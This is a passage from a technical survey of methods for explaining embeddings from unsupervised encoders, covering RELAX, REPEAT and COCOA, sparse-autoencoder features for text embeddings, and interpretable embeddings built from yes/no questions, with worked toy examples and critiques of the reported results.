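The experiments used an autoencoder for the handwritten digits of MNIST, another for the heartbeat recordings of ECG5000, and, for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an image encoder trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no labels. For each test input, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with a baseline value and measured how far the embedding moved. It moved sharply at first and then more slowly, and much further than when they replaced random ones. Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. Any sensible score should pass this test, because the scores are computed from changes in the embedding.

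The top-ranked training examples belonged to the same class as the test input much more often than the bottom-ranked ones, although neither the encoders nor the scores used class labels. The methods that use only embeddings usually beat those that estimate changes in error.

They also compared four MNIST encoders with different training objectives. Three were autoencoders, trained to rebuild an image, remove noise from it or fill in a missing part, and the fourth was trained to classify the digits. The classifier's pixel scores correlated with the autoencoders' about as strongly (0.32 to 0.44) as the autoencoders' did with each other (0.31 to 0.39). This is roughly how well the gazes of two people looking at the same picture agree. For the scores of training examples, the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.12, and the lowest ones involved the classifier.

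Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that encoders with different objectives are not interchangeable. If so, switching from one to another would mean redoing the explanation. But they did not compare encoders trained with the same objective from different random starting points, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs.

### RELAX hides parts of the image

The gradient of cosine similarity is zero for every pixel when the input is compared with itself, because the similarity is already 1, its maximum, and no small change to the input can raise it. The input's own embedding is therefore one of the blind points that Bin Zaqy and Bent described.

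RELAX avoids the problem by making large changes. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, hide random parts of an image, encode what is left and compute its cosine similarity s to the embedding of the full image. The importance of pixel i is

Rᵢ = E[s(h, h̄)·Mᵢ] ≈ (1/N) Σₙ s(h, h̄ₙ)·Mᵢ(n),

where h is the embedding of the full image, h̄ₙ is its embedding under mask n, and Mᵢ(n) runs from 0 for a hidden pixel to 1 for a visible one. A pixel scores high if the embedding tends to stay the same when the pixel is visible. Each mask starts as a random seven-by-seven grid of zeros and ones, which the program enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and crops at a random position. The masks therefore hide patches rather than scattered pixels.

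Suppose the toy encoder adds up the contributions of the two words, and each word is visible half the time. The full message has a similarity of 1 to itself, "late" alone has 0.97 and "refund" alone has 0.77. If the empty message counts as 0, averaging over the four masks gives RELAX scores of (1 + 0.97)/4 = 0.49 for "late" and (1 + 0.77)/4 = 0.44 for "refund". Label-free importance ranks the words the same way, but gives "late" more than three times the score of "refund". RELAX scores have no natural zero. A pixel that never affects the embedding still gets the average similarity multiplied by its average visibility, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

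RELAX attaches an uncertainty to each pixel, defined as the variance of s(h, h̄)·Mᵢ over random masks. Wickstrøm and colleagues estimate it as

Uᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (s(h, h̄ₙ) − Rᵢ)²·Mᵢ(n).

A pixel's uncertainty is high if the similarity varies a lot among the masks that leave the pixel visible. A variant called U-RELAX sets the importance of the most uncertain pixels to zero.

More masks make the estimates more accurate. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error in a pixel's importance stays below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

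N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

The paper uses 3,000 masks and states that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. But under the paper's own bound with δ = 0.01, 3,000 masks guarantee only an error below about 0.03, and guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 26,500 masks. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual error is probably smaller, and the paper's test results hardly varied over three runs. Still, an error of 0.03 could matter for individual pixels, since even the two words in the toy example differ by only 0.05.

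In tests on photographs, the pixel rated most important usually lay on an object that people had outlined. For the SimCLR encoder on PASCAL VOC, it did so in 68.7 per cent of images with RELAX and 60.1 per cent with the best gradient baseline. The baselines were weak because they averaged the gradients of all the dimensions, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. The test also assumes that the encoder relies on objects, so a correct explanation of an encoder that relied on the background would get a low score. A second test checked whether high-scoring pixels mattered to a classifier, but the classifier was AlexNet, a separate network, rather than a head on the encoder being explained.

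Wickstrøm and colleagues also asked 13 people to choose the best explanation for each of ten images. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX got 29, the three gradient methods got 21 together, and a random map got 1. Some participants said they preferred RELAX because it highlighted whole objects, while the gradient methods highlighted edges. This shows that people like the maps, but not that the maps are correct, because the participants had no way of knowing which pixels the encoder used.

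### A variable score can still be clearly important

In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) criticised RELAX's measure of uncertainty. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its score is above 2, and two pixels have scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. RELAX would assign the second pixel much more uncertainty, but a user who wants to know whether each pixel matters has no reason to doubt either, because both scores are clearly above the threshold.

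REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with different masks. In each run, a pixel counts as important if its score is above the image's average. If p is the share of runs in which it counts, the uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is zero when all runs agree and highest when they split evenly. But to rank the important pixels, the published formula weights each run in which a pixel counts by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the image, and uses the weighted share as p. A pixel that counts in every run with half the highest score therefore gets p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, even though the runs agree completely. This partly brings back the problem that REPEAT was meant to solve.

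REPEAT still did better than RELAX in tests by Wickstrøm and colleagues. One test compared a trained encoder with a randomised one, which should produce more disordered uncertainty maps. With a ResNet-50 encoder on PASCAL VOC, the relative increase in disorder was 0.48 for REPEAT and −0.08 for RELAX. Another test used the uncertainty to separate ordinary photographs from satellite images, which were unlike anything in the encoder's training data. REPEAT separated them perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.000. RELAX scored 0.000, which also means perfect separation but in the wrong direction, because it was less uncertain about the satellite images. REPEAT made the same error, scoring 0.001, when the unfamiliar images were small pictures of clothes and the encoder was a vision transformer. The researchers suspect that the pictures' large black backgrounds caused this.

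Their appendix gives an error of about 0.035 for the original 3,000 masks, with a probability of 0.95, which also contradicts the earlier claim of 0.01. They cut the number of masks to about 1,000 per run. Their argument relies on the similarities falling between 0.5 and 0.84, but RELAX averages the similarity multiplied by the mask value, and that product is zero whenever the pixel is hidden. The smaller number is still defensible, because for values between 0 and 0.84 the standard form of the bound guarantees an error below 0.04 with a probability of more than 0.95.

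### COCOA compares the input with chosen examples

Lin and colleagues object to comparing an input with itself for two reasons. First, users often want to know why an input resembles something else, such as why a photograph resembles pictures of dogs. Second, a part of the input can raise the similarity to the original merely by moving the embedding away from meaningless noise.

Their method, COCOA, uses two sets of examples. The corpus contains what the input might resemble, and the foil contains what to contrast it with. For the message "I was charged twice, thanks", the corpus could be a hundred billing complaints and the foil a random sample of all messages. The number to explain is

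γ(x) = (average cosine similarity of x to the corpus) − (average cosine similarity of x to the foil).

Any attribution method that works on a single output can then show which words make the message more like a billing complaint than like messages in general.

Lin and colleagues tested this with an insertion score. They started from a blurred image, restored its pixels in order of importance, and recorded the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus's class. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so it is high if the first few pixels are enough for recognition. The corpus was 100 images of one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. The table shows results for images of the same class as the corpus. "Own" means the number to explain was the cosine similarity to the image's own embedding. With RISE, a masking method, this is the same as RELAX.

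| Attribution method | Compared with | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Own | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.631 |
| Integrated Gradients | Corpus and foil | 0.422 | 0.386 | 0.807 |
| Gradient SHAP | Own | 0.409 | 0.500 | 0.691 |
| Gradient SHAP | Corpus and foil | 0.445 | 0.508 | 0.788 |
| RISE | Own | 0.396 | 0.630 | 0.704 |
| RISE | Corpus and foil | 0.456 | 0.663 | 0.840 |
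| Random order | – | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.624 |

COCOA does best in eight of the nine comparisons, all except CIFAR-10 with Integrated Gradients, where it scores 0.386 against 0.403. Even there, it did better when Lin and colleagues removed the important pixels instead of adding them. The gap is widest on the X-rays, where the task was to recognise abnormal bones. With Integrated Gradients, similarity to the image's own embedding did no better than a random order of pixels (0.631 against 0.624).

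When the corpus came from a different class than the image, explanations of the image's own embedding often did worse than chance. On the X-rays, RISE scored 0.330 with the image's own embedding, 0.406 with a random order and 0.590 with COCOA. This is expected because the pixels that make a normal X-ray look like itself are not the ones that make it look slightly abnormal.

COCOA had an advantage in these tests because the analyst told it which class to explain and the classifier then scored it on that class. To choose 100 abnormal X-rays, someone must also know which ones are abnormal. Such a corpus roughly defines a task, so COCOA sits between task-free and task-specific explanation. The corpus can be small, though, since Lin and colleagues found that a single image can be enough for good performance and that results barely changed beyond about 20 images.

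For encoders that embed images and text in the same space, the corpus can be a caption. Lin and colleagues used CLIP, an encoder pair of this type, to compare "This is a photo of a bee" with the same caption for a flower, and the resulting map highlighted the bee. They name one fundamental limit, that COCOA can't explain a corpus the encoder has learned nothing about. The formula would still produce scores in this case, but the user couldn't tell from them that there was a problem.

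### Keeping the information in a graph's embedding

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, don't use similarity at all. For a graph G with the embedding Z, they look for the subgraph S that maximises

I(Z; S) − β·I(G; S).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards subgraphs that are informative about the embedding. The second penalises subgraphs for retaining information about the graph and, like TAGE's size penalty, prevents the whole graph from automatically getting the best score. These quantities are intractable to compute exactly, so Zheng and colleagues train one network to propose subgraphs and another to distinguish genuine subgraph-embedding pairs from shuffled ones.

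On artificial graphs with a known structure, the method recovered 27 per cent of the correct edges with five guesses, compared with 19 per cent for the best gradient baseline. On three collections of real molecules and proteins, it beat the gradient baselines by only 1 to 3.5 per cent. Methods with access to the task labels did better on two of the three collections.

They also prove that if the embedding contains everything in the graph that is relevant to a later task and nothing else, then any subgraph is exactly as informative about the embedding as about the task's labels. A good explanation of the embedding is then also a good explanation for the task. But an embedding that serves several unrelated tasks always contains information that each task doesn't need. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that a subgraph is at least as informative about the embedding as about the labels,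 so a subgraph could be highly informative about the embedding but uninformative about the task.

### Each similarity is a default head

The similarity methods all reduce the embedding to a weighted sum of its dimensions, as a linear head does, so choosing a similarity amounts to choosing a head. The papers don't describe their methods this way, but it follows from their formulas.

For label-free importance, the explained number is g(x̃) = w·f(x̃) with w = f(x), so the head's weights are the input's own embedding. RELAX uses the same weights, up to a constant factor, on embeddings scaled to length one. For COCOA, Lin and colleagues prove that

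γ(x̃) = (f(x̃)/‖f(x̃)‖) · v,

where v is the average of the corpus embeddings minus the average of the foil embeddings, all scaled to length one. COCOA's head therefore points from the foil to the corpus. The gradient baselines in the RELAX paper give every dimension the same weight.

A default head explains a later head only to the extent that the two have similar weights. Let h = f(x) be the embedding and w the weights of the later head. These weights can be split into a part along h and a remainder u at right angles to it:

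w = c·h + u, with c = (w·h)/‖h‖².

If the attribution method is linear, the explanation of the later head's score splits in the same way:

aᵢ(w·f) = c·bᵢ + aᵢ(u·f).

The first part is the label-free score multiplied by a constant. The second part depends on the task. If the baseline's embedding is zero, the second part sums to zero over the input parts, but it can move credit between them. Suppose a later head uses only the third dimension, with weights (0, 0, 1). Its score for "late refund" is 0.5, all from "refund". The constant c is 0.5/5.25, or about 0.095, so the label-free part gives 0.38 to "late" and 0.12 to "refund". The total is correct, but three quarters of the credit goes to "late", which contributed nothing to the score.

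The error depends on how closely the head's weights line up with the embedding. If the weights point in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, their cosine similarity to a given embedding is typically around 0.02, so almost all of the explanation lies in the task-dependent part. Trained heads don't point in random directions and may line up more closely, but none of the experiments above measures this directly.

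Label-free importance also uses a different head for each input. If "refund" scores high in one message and low in another, the word may have affected the embedding differently, or the head's weights may have changed. COCOA uses the same weights for every input. When the corpus consists of billing complaints and the foil consists of other messages, COCOA's direction is the difference between two class averages, which is a simple classifier. This probably explains much of COCOA's success in tests that use a trained classifier.

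Other methods summarize the embedding by its length. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) makes attribution maps for an image encoder from the squared length of its features, and Zheng and colleagues' gradient baselines used the length. At the input being explained, the gradient of the squared length is exactly twice the gradient of the label-free inner product. If the encoder always outputs vectors of length one, the squared length is constant, so both gradients are zero and plain gradient methods don't work with either summary.

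### Explaining similarity in 2026

Researchers differ in which comparison they explain. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) explains a frozen image encoder through the similarity between two views of the same image, and applies the same procedure to image-caption similarity in CLIP. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* compares the embedding of a location with that of an image. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) examines explanations of the similarity between two nodes, a problem it describes as unexplored in earlier work on unsupervised graph learning.

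Nishankar and colleagues also found modern vision transformers so robust that hiding an important region often leaves the prediction unchanged. Across their benchmark, the usual masking-based faithfulness scores were indistinguishable from noise. They tested explanations of predictions rather than embeddings. If embeddings are equally robust, RELAX's similarities would hardly vary from mask to mask, and sampling error could hide the differences between pixels.

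*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) criticises attribution maps for explaining only one comparison at a time. Its method finds directions in the embedding space that correspond to concepts such as texture, shape or colour. It then shifts the embeddings of two images along each direction and measures how much their similarity changes. It can also do this for a whole cluster of images. The method produces a list of concepts instead of a pixel map, though it can add maps for pairs of images.

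Explaining the similarity of a pair avoids the problem of the default head if people use the embedding to measure similarity. In the company's message search, the similarity between the query and a stored message determines the ranking, so explaining that similarity explains the actual output. The same explanation may not apply to a fraud head trained next year, because that head will have its own weights.

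## Third view: replace the dimensions with readable ones

Researchers who take the third view agree with Lin and colleagues that single dimensions lack meaning, but they don't want to reduce the embedding to one similarity either. They build new units from the embedding and design them for people to read.

Their argument starts from the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few of them occur in any one input. Suppose a toy encoder with two dimensions has to represent three topics. It can give them equally spaced directions, such as (1, 0) for refunds, (−0.5, 0.87) for delays and (−0.5, −0.87) for passwords. Together, the two dimensions identify the topic of any message that has only one. But a value of −0.5 on the first dimension alone can mean either delays or passwords. If real encoders work this way, sorting thousands of messages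 by dimension 812 will turn up a mixture of concepts, because each concept is spread over many dimensions that it shares with other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder can learn readable units from embeddings, which are then named after training. Question-based embeddings instead define each new dimension in advance as the answer to a yes/no question, such as "Does the message mention a payment?" A small model then learns to predict the answer from the original embedding.

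### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

A sparse autoencoder computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary, keeps the few strongest entries and adds them up to approximate the embedding. For an embedding h, the usual equations are

z = TopK(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The vector z contains one strength for each sparse feature, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, a direction in the embedding space. In the encoder studies below, the dictionary has at least twice as many entries as the embedding has dimensions, and often many times more, while k is between 16 and 128.

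Training needs embeddings but no labels. An early application to text embeddings came from O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. With the top-k rule in place, their loss amounts to

L = (1/d)·‖h − ĥ‖² + α·L_aux.

The first term is the average squared error over the d dimensions. The second revives dead features, which are no longer active on any input and so have stopped learning. It trains the strongest of them to predict the remaining error h − ĥ. The top-k rule avoids a problem with older sparse autoencoders, which kept most features inactive by penalising the total strength, but in doing so also pushed the remaining strengths below their true values.

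In a toy example, the embedding of "late refund" is (2, −1, 0.5) and the dictionary has five features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the biases are zero and each feature's strength is the inner product of its direction with the embedding.

| Feature | Direction | Strength before the top-k rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 2.2 |
| Refund | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Double charge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.4 |
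| Thanks | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | −0.5 |
| Login trouble | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 |

With k = 2, only "delay" and "refund" remain. The reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.76, −1.32, 0.5), and the squared error of 0.16 is about 3 per cent of the embedding's squared length. With k = 3, the reconstruction is exact, but the explanation includes a double charge that the message doesn't mention.

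The features also explain any linear head that arrives later. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a head with weights w gives

w·h = Σᵢ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_dec + w·(h − ĥ).

The head (1, 0, 2) gives "late refund" a score of 3, of which 1.76 comes from "delay", 1.00 from "refund" and 0.24 from the reconstruction error. For the head (0, −1, 0), the score is 1: "delay" contributes 1.32 and the error subtracts 0.32. An error of 3 per cent in the embedding can therefore greatly change a particular head's score, so an accurate explanation has to report the error term along with the named ones.

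### Naming the features and scoring the names

The features of a trained autoencoder have numbers but no names, so O'Neill and colleagues used two language models to name them and check the names. The Interpreter read the five paper abstracts that activated a feature most strongly, along with some that did not activate it, and wrote a label. The Predictor received the label and six other abstracts, half of which activated the feature, and rated its confidence that each abstract activated the feature from −1 to 1. A label's score is the correlation between these ratings and the truth, coded as 1 for active and −1 for inactive.

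For example, the Predictor might output 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for the active abstracts and −0.9, −0.7 and −0.8 for the inactive ones. It gets one of the six abstracts wrong, and the correlation is 0.88.

O'Neill and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers, then trained separate autoencoders for the two fields. Median label scores were between 0.85 and 0.98 in astrophysics and between 0.65 and 0.71 in machine learning. Some features represented a subject, such as the cosmic microwave background. One responded to abstracts that criticise or refute a theory, whatever the theory was about.

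Labels that are too broad can still score well. If a feature responds only to spiral galaxies and its label is "galaxies", most randomly chosen inactive abstracts will still be easy to reject. The correlation also doesn't account for how strongly a feature is active. Six abstracts is a small sample for judging a single label, although the median over thousands of features is more reliable. A comparison with the scores of labels from a randomised model would also help.

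Dictionaries with fewer features, and fewer active at once, got better label scores. O'Neill and colleagues suspect this is because the features are coarser and therefore easier to recognise. But those dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings less well. The error was about 23 per cent of the variance with 3,072 features and 16 active, and about 9 per cent with 12,288 features and 128 active. Most of that improvement came from the number of active features. Raising it from 16 to 128 roughly halved the error, whereas doubling the dictionary size without changing the number active reduced the error by only 8 to 12 per cent. An analyst who wants a small error therefore has to read more feature names for each text.

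O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether editing a feature changes search results as its label suggests. They set one of a query's active features to zero, raised an unrelated one and asked a language model to identify the changed features from the new results. At the same similarity to the original query (0.75), this worked about 20 per cent better than having a language model rewrite the query. The test is stronger than labelling because it changes the embedding, but it covered only features whose labels had already scored above 0.9.

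### Preserving the ranking of search results

Squared error treats each embedding separately, while search depends on the relations between embeddings. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, therefore added a second loss for queries and documents. It first converts the scores f(q, d) of a query's documents into shares that add up to one:

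P(q, d) = exp(f(q, d)) / Σ_d′ exp(f(q, d′)).

It then compares the shares before and after reconstruction:

L_KLD = Σ_q Σ_d P(q, d)·log[P(q, d) / P(q̂, d̂)].

Suppose two documents score 2 and 1 for a query, which gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If both score 1.5 after reconstruction, the shares become equal and the loss is 0.11. If they score 1.5 and 0.5, the shares stay the same and the loss is zero, even though both scores are 0.5 too low.

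As printed, the sum covers only documents relevant to the query. Most queries in MS MARCO, the search collection used for training, have only one passage marked relevant. For those queries, the passage's share of the sum would always be 1 and the loss always zero, so training presumably included other passages too.

Kang and colleagues applied the method to BGE, a general-purpose text encoder, and measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first relevant result. When they searched directly with the sparse features, with 128 active, the extra loss raised the score from 0.276 to 0.331. The reconstructed embeddings scored 0.346, close to the originals' 0.361. On other collections from the BEIR benchmark, however, reconstruction lowered the score from 0.370 to 0.341 with 128 active features and to 0.255 with 32.

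This loss has a task prior that favours search. It preserves the differences between embeddings that affect how documents are ranked, but a fraud-detection head may depend on other differences. Plain squared error also has a task prior, because it favours whatever varies most across the training texts.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, used plain reconstruction on SimLM, an encoder built for search, and examined the names more thoroughly. Their autoencoder had 32 features for every dimension and was trained on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and about half a million queries. Before naming each feature, they gave a language model the nine passages that activated it most and one random passage that didn't activate it, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model was right 86 per cent of the time when 32 features were active per passage and 76 per cent of the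 time with 128, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Search quality improved with the larger number of active features, with reciprocal rank rising from 0.328 to 0.371, compared with 0.411 for the original embeddings.

People then tested the names by reading the names and strengths of a passage's active features and trying to pick out the passage from among ten. They were right for 94 per cent of 600 passages. They also predicted which of two passages the encoder would rank higher for a query, with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy. Very common features tended to be abstract, so Park and colleagues gave rare ones more weight in the lists.

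Few explanation methods for embeddings have been tested this way. The test is easier than it sounds, though, because the nine wrong passages were random, so knowing the topic would usually be enough to rule them out. All the names came from the dictionary with 32 active features, which had the clearest features but kept only 80 per cent of the original search quality. Nobody tested names for the more accurate reconstruction.

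### Sentence encoders, tokens and language models

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final 1,024-dimensional output of the sentence encoder E5, using 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia and always keeping 32 features active. Dictionaries of 4,096, 8,192 and 12,288 features retained 91.4, 92.1 and 92.6 per cent of the variance, so tripling the size gained little here too. The language model that named the features could mark one as unlabelable if its sentences had nothing clear in common. Shin and Kim report that most features got a name, but they had first filtered out features whose directions were too similar to others, and they did not test the names on new sentences.

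The following table compares results for autoencoders trained on finished encoder embeddings. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the fewest active features tested and the second for the most. Since the encoders and texts differ, a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

| Study | Encoder | Active features | Variance retained | Search score retained on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
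| O'Neill and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small | 16 / 128 | 77% / 91% | – |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE | 32 / 128 | – | 83% / 96% |
| Park and colleagues | SimLM | 32 / 128 | 81% / 89% | 80% / 90% |
| Shin and Kim | E5 | 32 | 93% | – |

Other recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to different vectors, so their results don't directly apply here. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the vectors that an encoder computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) before combining them into one embedding. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text, summed each feature's strengths over a document and searched with BM25, a classic keyword formula that gives rare terms more weight. For Contriever, an older search encoder, the average score on BEIR rose from 0.415 with the normal embeddings to 0.474. On LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of search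 with one vector per text, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 20 results rose from 3 to 51 per cent.

Clavié and colleagues conclude that encoders learn more than their normal scoring method reveals. A feature found in the token vectors may therefore describe content that the encoder drops when it merges those vectors into the single stored embedding, which would make the feature misleading as an explanation of that embedding. About a third of the features responded to particular words, such as "bridge" in any context, and most of the others responded to broad topics.

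*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gets its features from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that generates text, instead of from an encoder. The method runs each document through the model and applies a sparse autoencoder to the internal activations. It then takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the document, which yields a list of 65,536 numbers, one per feature. Most of the features have names.

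These lists can separate texts by how they are written as well as by subject. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the sparse features returned a text that kept repeating itself. In another test, they compared film descriptions across genres and answers across tones, looking for the features whose frequency differed most. A language model scored how well the names of the top features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

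This is a useful way to analyse documents, but it replaces the company's encoder instead of explaining it. Even if Llama has a feature for sarcasm, the 3,072 stored numbers may not contain any information about sarcasm.

### Features that still mix meanings

Several published sparse features have more than one meaning, although each is supposed to have only one. In Shin and Kim's dictionary, one feature responds to the football club Ajax, to ships called Ajax and to the Greek hero. In Kang and colleagues' list of the strongest features for a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, the fourth is "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". For the query "when does the fall start", Park and colleagues found a feature named "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts". Each of these features seems to respond to a word rather than a concept. They may describe the encoder faithfully, since it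 could well place all texts containing "Ajax" in a similar direction, but they don't help a reader who wants to know which Ajax a text is about.

Removing a feature doesn't always remove its subject either. Shin and Kim set the jumping feature to zero in a query about a record for the longest jump. Other Olympic records replaced most of the jumping results, as intended, but a sentence about Mike Powell, the world record holder in the long jump, stayed fourth in the results. Other features probably carried some of the same content.

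The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues matched every feature in a larger dictionary with the most similar direction in a smaller one. Some features reappeared almost unchanged. Others each covered part of a broader topic from the smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. A few had no close match, which suggests the smaller dictionary missed part of what the embeddings contain.

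These methods have not found a single correct list of units in an embedding. The dictionary size, which the analyst chooses, determines whether "refunds" is one feature or is split into late, partial and refused refunds. O'Neill and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping features that tend to occur together into families with a general parent and more specific children, but only 23 to 41 per cent of the features belonged to a family in which the names were reliable. Park and colleagues add that dictionaries are known to be incomplete and to depend on the training texts.

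A company can accept this if it treats the dictionary as part of its documentation and freezes it together with the encoder. The feature names then stay valid for every later head. If the company later trains a larger dictionary, it will have to name and check the features again.

### Yes/no questions as dimensions

The other route makes each dimension a yes/no question, which is already readable and needs no separate name. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, trace the idea to a system in which experts wrote such questions about patients' clinical notes. QA-Emb (Benara and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the questions. It was built to predict brain activity from the text a person was hearing or reading, and it relied on six prompts written for that task. According to Sun and colleagues, such prompts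 tend to produce generic questions, many of which get the answer "yes" for almost every text.

The paper's method, CQG-MBQA, doesn't need a particular task. It uses an encoder to group similar texts and later to predict the answers.

1. Embed a large collection of texts and divide the embeddings into clusters.
2. For each cluster, show a language model some of its texts, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere. Ask for questions whose answer is "yes" for the cluster's own texts and "no" for all the others.
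3. Have a language model answer each question for a fresh sample of texts and calculate the question's quality.
4. Keep the best questions and remove near-duplicates.
5. Have a language model answer the remaining questions for a limited number of texts. Train a small model for each question to predict the answer from the frozen embedding.

The texts from neighbouring clusters keep the questions specific. Sun and colleagues give the example of a cluster with whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates the cluster from both, and it still applies to animals outside the collection, such as bats.

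The quality of a question is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside:

quality = yes_in / n_in − yes_out / n_out.

If four out of five texts from the cluster get a "yes" and one out of five texts from outside it does, the quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A question that always gets a "yes" has a quality of zero.

Without the small models in the last step, the method would be too expensive for large collections. Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages would cost about $245,000 with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model at the time. With the small models, it costs about $41. The small models' answers agree with the language model's 96 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because the questions are designed to get a "no" for most texts, so a model that always answered "no" might also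 agree often.

In effect, each small model is a probe whose labels come from a language model.

### Counting the questions a reader must check

Sun and colleagues measure how hard an explanation is to read by its cognitive load. For two texts with the answer lists u and v, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", this is

load = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_m·v_m,

the number of questions with a "yes" for both texts. If the answers to four questions are (1, 1, 0, 1) for one message and (1, 0, 0, 1) for another, the load is 2. The cosine similarity of the two lists is the load divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of "yes" answers, here 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. The shared questions therefore account for the similarity completely, and each contributes the same amount.

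On seven datasets in which people had rated the similarity of sentences, the average load was 449 for CQG-MBQA and 1,467 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb. CQG-MBQA also had a higher rank correlation with the human ratings, 0.776 against 0.652. A list of the tokens in each text had a load of only 6 but a lower correlation, 0.562.

449 questions is an improvement, but still too many to read to find out why two sentences are similar. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, reduce that number by arranging the questions in levels. They divided about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five, three times in a row, to get 200, 1,000 and finally 4,996 clusters. A language model wrote ten questions for each cluster. After near-duplicates were removed, the four levels had 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914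 questions.

Unlike Sun and colleagues, they did not keep only the best questions for each cluster. They used the quality score only to choose between two similar questions, so a poor question with no close duplicate stayed in. The score is also coarse, because it is based on five texts inside the cluster and five outside.

Each question below the top level has a parent one level up. A language model finds it by turning the questions into statements, and a second model estimates which statement from the parent cluster follows most clearly from the more specific one. Explanations of similarity then show the parents instead of the original questions. In one example, two texts about blood pressure both get a "yes" to "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" and to a question about a clinical or educational context. Both questions have the parent "Does the article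 discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", so the reader checks one question instead of two. The embedding doesn't change, so the task scores stay the same.

The next table gives the average scores (maximum 100) for each level and for two comparisons. Oda and colleagues' frozen encoder belongs to the AnglE family of encoders.

| Embedding | Questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
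|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| CQG-MBQA, reproduced | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| AnglE, original embedding | – | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Oda and colleagues recommend the third level as the best compromise because the fourth sharply increases cognitive load but improves scores only slightly. The gain is small for sentence similarity, where four times as many questions add half a point. In search, however, the fourth level is 16 per cent better than the third, perhaps because finding one passage among many requires more specific questions.

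Users can also adjust the threshold for a "yes". Task scores were highest when a probability of only about 0.3 from the small models counted as a "yes", and higher thresholds reduced both the load and the scores. With a high threshold and a limited number of questions, general questions worked better than a random selection of specific ones, because most texts got a "no" to nearly every specific question.

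Replacing questions with their parents can introduce errors that the load doesn't measure. For many pairs of levels, a little over two thirds of the specific questions clearly implied the more general ones above them. In the remaining cases, the reader sees a general question whose answer doesn't reliably follow from the specific one. The load also counts all questions as equally easy and leaves out those on which two texts differ, although these explain why the similarity isn't higher. An embedding with "no" for every answer would have a perfect load of zero. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that their questions need a broader evaluation by people.

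### What the answers leave out

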